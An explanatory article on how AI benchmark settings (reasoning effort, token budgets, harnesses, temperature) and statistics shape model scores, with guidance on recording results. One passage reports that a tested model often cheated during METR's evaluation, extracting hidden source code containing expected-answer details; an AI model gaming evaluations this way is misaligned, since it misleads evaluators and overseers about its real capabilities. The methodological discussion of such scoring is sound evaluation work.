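Testers who compare models at their best may tune them unevenly, because they may know one company's models well and spend more time on those. Picking the best run can also hide unreliability. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents using business software, a Claude Opus model and a Qwen model both had a best score of 0.80, but the Qwen model could not reproduce its result consistently.

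On some tasks, a model's score keeps rising as testers allow it more tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models far more tokens than published tests usually allow. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, raising the limit from 64,000 to five million tokens added 11.9 points on average, though the gain varied widely between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. All six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at the highest limit, so the study didn't find their best scores on that test.

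The extra tokens helped more when the software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it.

### Why risk assessors and researchers of everyday use need different tests

A risk assessor wants to know whether anyone could use a model to do serious harm. An attacker can choose the effort level, build a better harness and retry after a failure. If the assessor tests only a weak configuration, a low score may be poor evidence of what the attacker could do.

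UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the leading models' estimated time horizon in cybersecurity, at an 80% success rate, from roughly two hours to 14. No model finished The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours, until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens.

A low token limit also distorts comparisons between old and new models. Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the hardest tasks first, and newer models are the most likely to solve those. For models released over the past year, UK AISI found that the trend in time horizon was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. Small budgets are still worth testing because, as McFadyen and colleagues point out, they give an idea of what people with few resources could do.

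Someone studying everyday behaviour needs to test the configuration that people use. For example, a study of how often a chat assistant gives bad advice about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets should test the app with its own system prompt, default effort and classifiers, and with memories like those of real users. Dangerous advice from the app can still harm a patient even if the same weights would have answered correctly at maximum effort. A safe answer from the app is weak evidence that the weights are harmless, because the app's safeguards may be responsible, as they were for Claude Fable 5 on cyber tests.

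### Equal cost or equal time

Testers can also give both models the same amount of money or time. METR (2026) treats a model's score as a curve, s(x), where x is the money, tokens or time used, so a tester can either fix x and compare scores, or fix a score and compare how much each model needs to reach it. In the invented example, model A scores two points higher than model B at $1 per task. If 70 points is good enough, A reaches it for $0.50, while B's cheapest tested setting costs $1.

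If a user can put a dollar value on each point, they can subtract the cost and choose the option worth the most. At 10 cents a point, A is worth $6.50 per task at medium effort (70 × $0.10 − $0.50) and $6.40 at high effort, so medium is better. At 20 cents a point, A is worth $13.50 at medium and $13.80 at high, so high is better. B is worth less than A in both cases.

This comparison makes it harder for a model to rank highly just by using an enormous budget. METR cites the programming system AlphaCode, whose accuracy rose from almost zero to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. The comparison also suits a company with a fixed budget or a deadline.

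If two models are given the same budget in money or time, the result can change while their weights stay the same, because prices can change overnight and response times depend on how busy the servers are. Token limits avoid both problems, but models divide text into tokens differently, and prices per token differ. A small budget may also end the test before a stronger model's advantage appears. Testing several budgets and publishing the whole curve of scores against budget addresses this last problem, but it is expensive.

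OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort scored within one point of Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, while taking 61% less time and costing about half as much. Because the scores are so close, the difference in cost is easy to interpret. But Opus answered in place of Fable 5 on some of the index's tasks, so the comparison may be between Sol and two Claude models.

### Splitting a three-point gain

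A customer who moves from model A at medium effort to model B at high effort and gains three points can't tell from that result alone how much of the gain came from the model rather than the effort setting.

If the customer changes the model first, the score rises from 70 to 72, then to 73 when they raise the effort, so the new model appears to add two points and the higher effort one. If they raise the effort first, the score rises from 70 to 74, then falls to 73 when they change the model, so the higher effort appears to add four points and the new model to subtract one.

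The two answers disagree because higher effort helps A much more than B. Statisticians call this an interaction, and its size is

(73 − 72) − (74 − 70) = −3

If the interaction were zero, the split would be the same whether the model or the effort setting was changed first. Here, changing the model alone adds 2 points, raising the effort alone adds 4, and doing both adds only 3. The interaction is therefore −3, and it can't be attributed to either change alone.

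Publishing all four scores is more useful than averaging the two orders, because readers can find the comparison that matches their own decision. Averaging is a consistent convention that would credit the model with half a point and effort with 2.5, but no customer in the example would gain half a point by switching models. A customer who switches gains two points if they stay at medium effort and loses one if they stay at high effort.

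Bjarnason and colleagues found a much larger interaction in their real results. At the suggested temperatures, the two coding models scored as follows.

| Model | R2E-Gym | nano-agent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 31.4% |
| Devstral-2 | 34.9% | 63.5% |

Going from DeepSWE in R2E-Gym to Devstral in nano-agent raises the score by 29.1 points. Changing the model first adds 0.5 points, and changing the harness then adds 28.6. In the reverse order, changing the harness lowers the score by 3.0 points, and changing the model then raises it by 32.1. An analyst could therefore attribute almost all of the gain to either the model or the harness. DeepSWE's developers had trained it in R2E-Gym, which may have helped it there, but that doesn't explain why Devstral did so badly in the same harness.

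### How much of a gap is chance?

With a real benchmark, a three-point gain may also be luck. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance error in its score, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a 75% score on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 89), or about 4.6 points. A 95% confidence interval therefore extends about nine points on either side of the score.

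This calculation treats the 89 tasks as a random sample from a much larger collection, so it includes the variation due to chance in which tasks were chosen. Scores vary less when a tester reruns the same tasks, because a model solves some of them almost every time and others almost never.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this run-to-run variation by running each combination of model, harness and temperature ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each combination, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Two runs picked at random would usually differ by less. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. For Devstral in nano-agent it was 1.1, about half of what the formula above gives for 500 tasks.

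Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation in scores. In one example, two of Qwen3-32B's attempts to repair the same program at this setting began with the same 93 tokens. One attempt then searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. The other searched the whole folder and succeeded. Attempts usually diverged within the first 1% of their text, so small differences had plenty of time to grow.

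If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the true difference between two models, then the number of runs each model needs is roughly

n = 15.7 × σ² / δ²

If a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, nine runs per model give an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a one-point difference takes 36 runs per model. An interaction takes twice as many runs of each configuration as a simple difference of the same size, because it combines the errors of four scores instead of two.

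Even a hundred runs on the same 89 tasks, though, would leave doubt about how the models would do on other tasks. Neither harness in the study used compaction, so these figures may also be too low for long sessions in which each run gets a different summary.

### Designs that narrow down the cause

A crossed design tests every model with every setting, as in the table for A and B. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on five benchmarks under two kinds of feedback, with five attempts at each task in every combination. This showed which models and benchmarks benefited from feedback. But they used one harness throughout and a single effort level for each provider, xhigh for Anthropic and high for OpenAI, so they couldn't measure the effect of harness or effort level. Chen's experiment, in which three models acted on one another's summaries, was also crossed.

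Testing every combination of settings soon becomes impractical. Five settings with three options each give 243 configurations per model. A tester has to vary the settings most likely to matter and keep the rest fixed.

Changing one factor at a time requires fewer tests than trying every combination. Anthropic could attribute a six-point gap on Terminal-Bench to computing resources because it kept the model, harness and tasks the same. By contrast, METR changed both its tasks and its testing software before re-estimating the time horizons of 14 models in January 2026. The new estimates mostly stayed within the old margins of error, but any difference between old and new reflects the combined effect of both changes. Even when only one factor changes, the test measures its effect from a single starting point. If raising model A's effort setting adds four points, a tester shouldn't assume that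 model B would gain the same.

Pairing the tasks makes a comparison more precise at no extra cost. Both models attempt the same tasks, and the tester compares them task by task. Suppose A solves 67 of 89 tasks and B solves 70. If the tester ignores the pairing, the standard error of the 3.4-point gap is 6.3 points. Now suppose that B solved eight tasks that A failed, and A solved five that B failed. On the other 76 tasks, the models had the same result, so only 13 tasks separate them. The standard error becomes

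√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

where *b* is the share of tasks that only B solved (8/89) and *c* is the share that only A solved (5/89). This comes to 4.0 points. Pairing has removed over a third of the uncertainty, although the gap is still smaller than the standard error.

It also helps to alternate the two models during the same hours instead of testing one in June and the other in July. A busy server or an unannounced update is then more likely to affect both.

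### How current evaluators choose their settings

Evaluators follow different rules. The table draws on Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* and *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Epoch AI's documentation for the tests it runs itself, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

| Evaluator and test | How it chooses settings | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
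| Artificial Analysis, coding agents | A separate result for each combination of model, harness and reasoning setting | 3 |
| Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index | For reasoning models, the temperature the developer recommends, otherwise 0.6, and the longest output allowed | 1 to 5 |
| Epoch AI, own tests | The API's default temperature and an empty system prompt | Up to 16 |
| METR, time horizon | A harness chosen for each model on a small set of practice tasks, with token and time limits | 6 |

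Artificial Analysis says it evaluates all models for the Intelligence Index under identical conditions. It applies the same rules to every model, but the resulting temperature and output limit can differ. This is a sensible compromise between equal settings and suitable ones, as long as readers know about it. Epoch AI's tests are closer to using provider defaults, and METR's are closer to measuring each model at its best. For its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI takes each model's highest score on each benchmark across effort levels and providers.

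Settings can greatly affect a model's score. Anthropic reported 65% for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the GPQA Diamond science questions, but Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of three points. Epoch AI believes different settings caused the gap but couldn't identify which ones, because organisations that publish scores often leave out the prompt and temperature.

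Evaluators also need a rule for refusals. In its coding tests, Artificial Analysis reruns an attempt up to ten times if the provider's safety system blocks it, and scores it zero if every rerun fails. An attempt that the model itself refuses scores zero immediately. If another model takes over, the result counts as usual. Artificial Analysis also publishes the share of blocked attempts, so if 2% were blocked, readers can tell that refusals lowered the model's score by at most two points. There is no such simple limit on the effect of another model taking over.

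The scoring rule can matter more than any setting. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Leaving out those attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. If Sol's 270 hours were compared with the result of another model whose cheating was counted as failure, Sol could seem far ahead when much of the gap came from the grading.

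Some developers have begun to publish more than one score. For instance, OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.6 shows how performance changes with reasoning effort.

### What to record with a result

A short record can hold most of what another tester needs to know. This one describes the invented Model B at high effort.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | model-b-2026-11-03, with the same name in every response |
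| Date | 1–3 December 2026 |
| Reasoning effort | High, set explicitly; average of 9,400 reasoning tokens per task |
| Tools | Command line and file editor; no web access |
| Harness version | ExampleAgent 2.3, with its standard system prompt |
| Retries | Up to five after technical errors; none after refusals or wrong answers |
| Fallbacks | Off; four of 267 attempts ended in a refusal and scored zero |
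| Compaction | At 160,000 tokens, with summaries by the same model; used in 31 attempts |
| Memory | Off; a new session for every attempt |
| Provider | The developer's own API |
| Cost | $1.80 and 11 minutes per task |
| Result and scoring | 73% over three attempts at each of 89 tasks; cheating counts as failure |

Software such as Inspect can fill in much of this automatically, but the cost it logs may be lower than a provider's bill. UK AISI explains that Anthropic charges for some requests that a classifier declines before any text appears. Inspect can't identify these requests once a substitute model has answered, so it leaves the charges out.

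Some facts will be unavailable, such as which version of a safety classifier was running that day. The record should list these as unknown, because a reader who sees no entry may assume that nothing changed.
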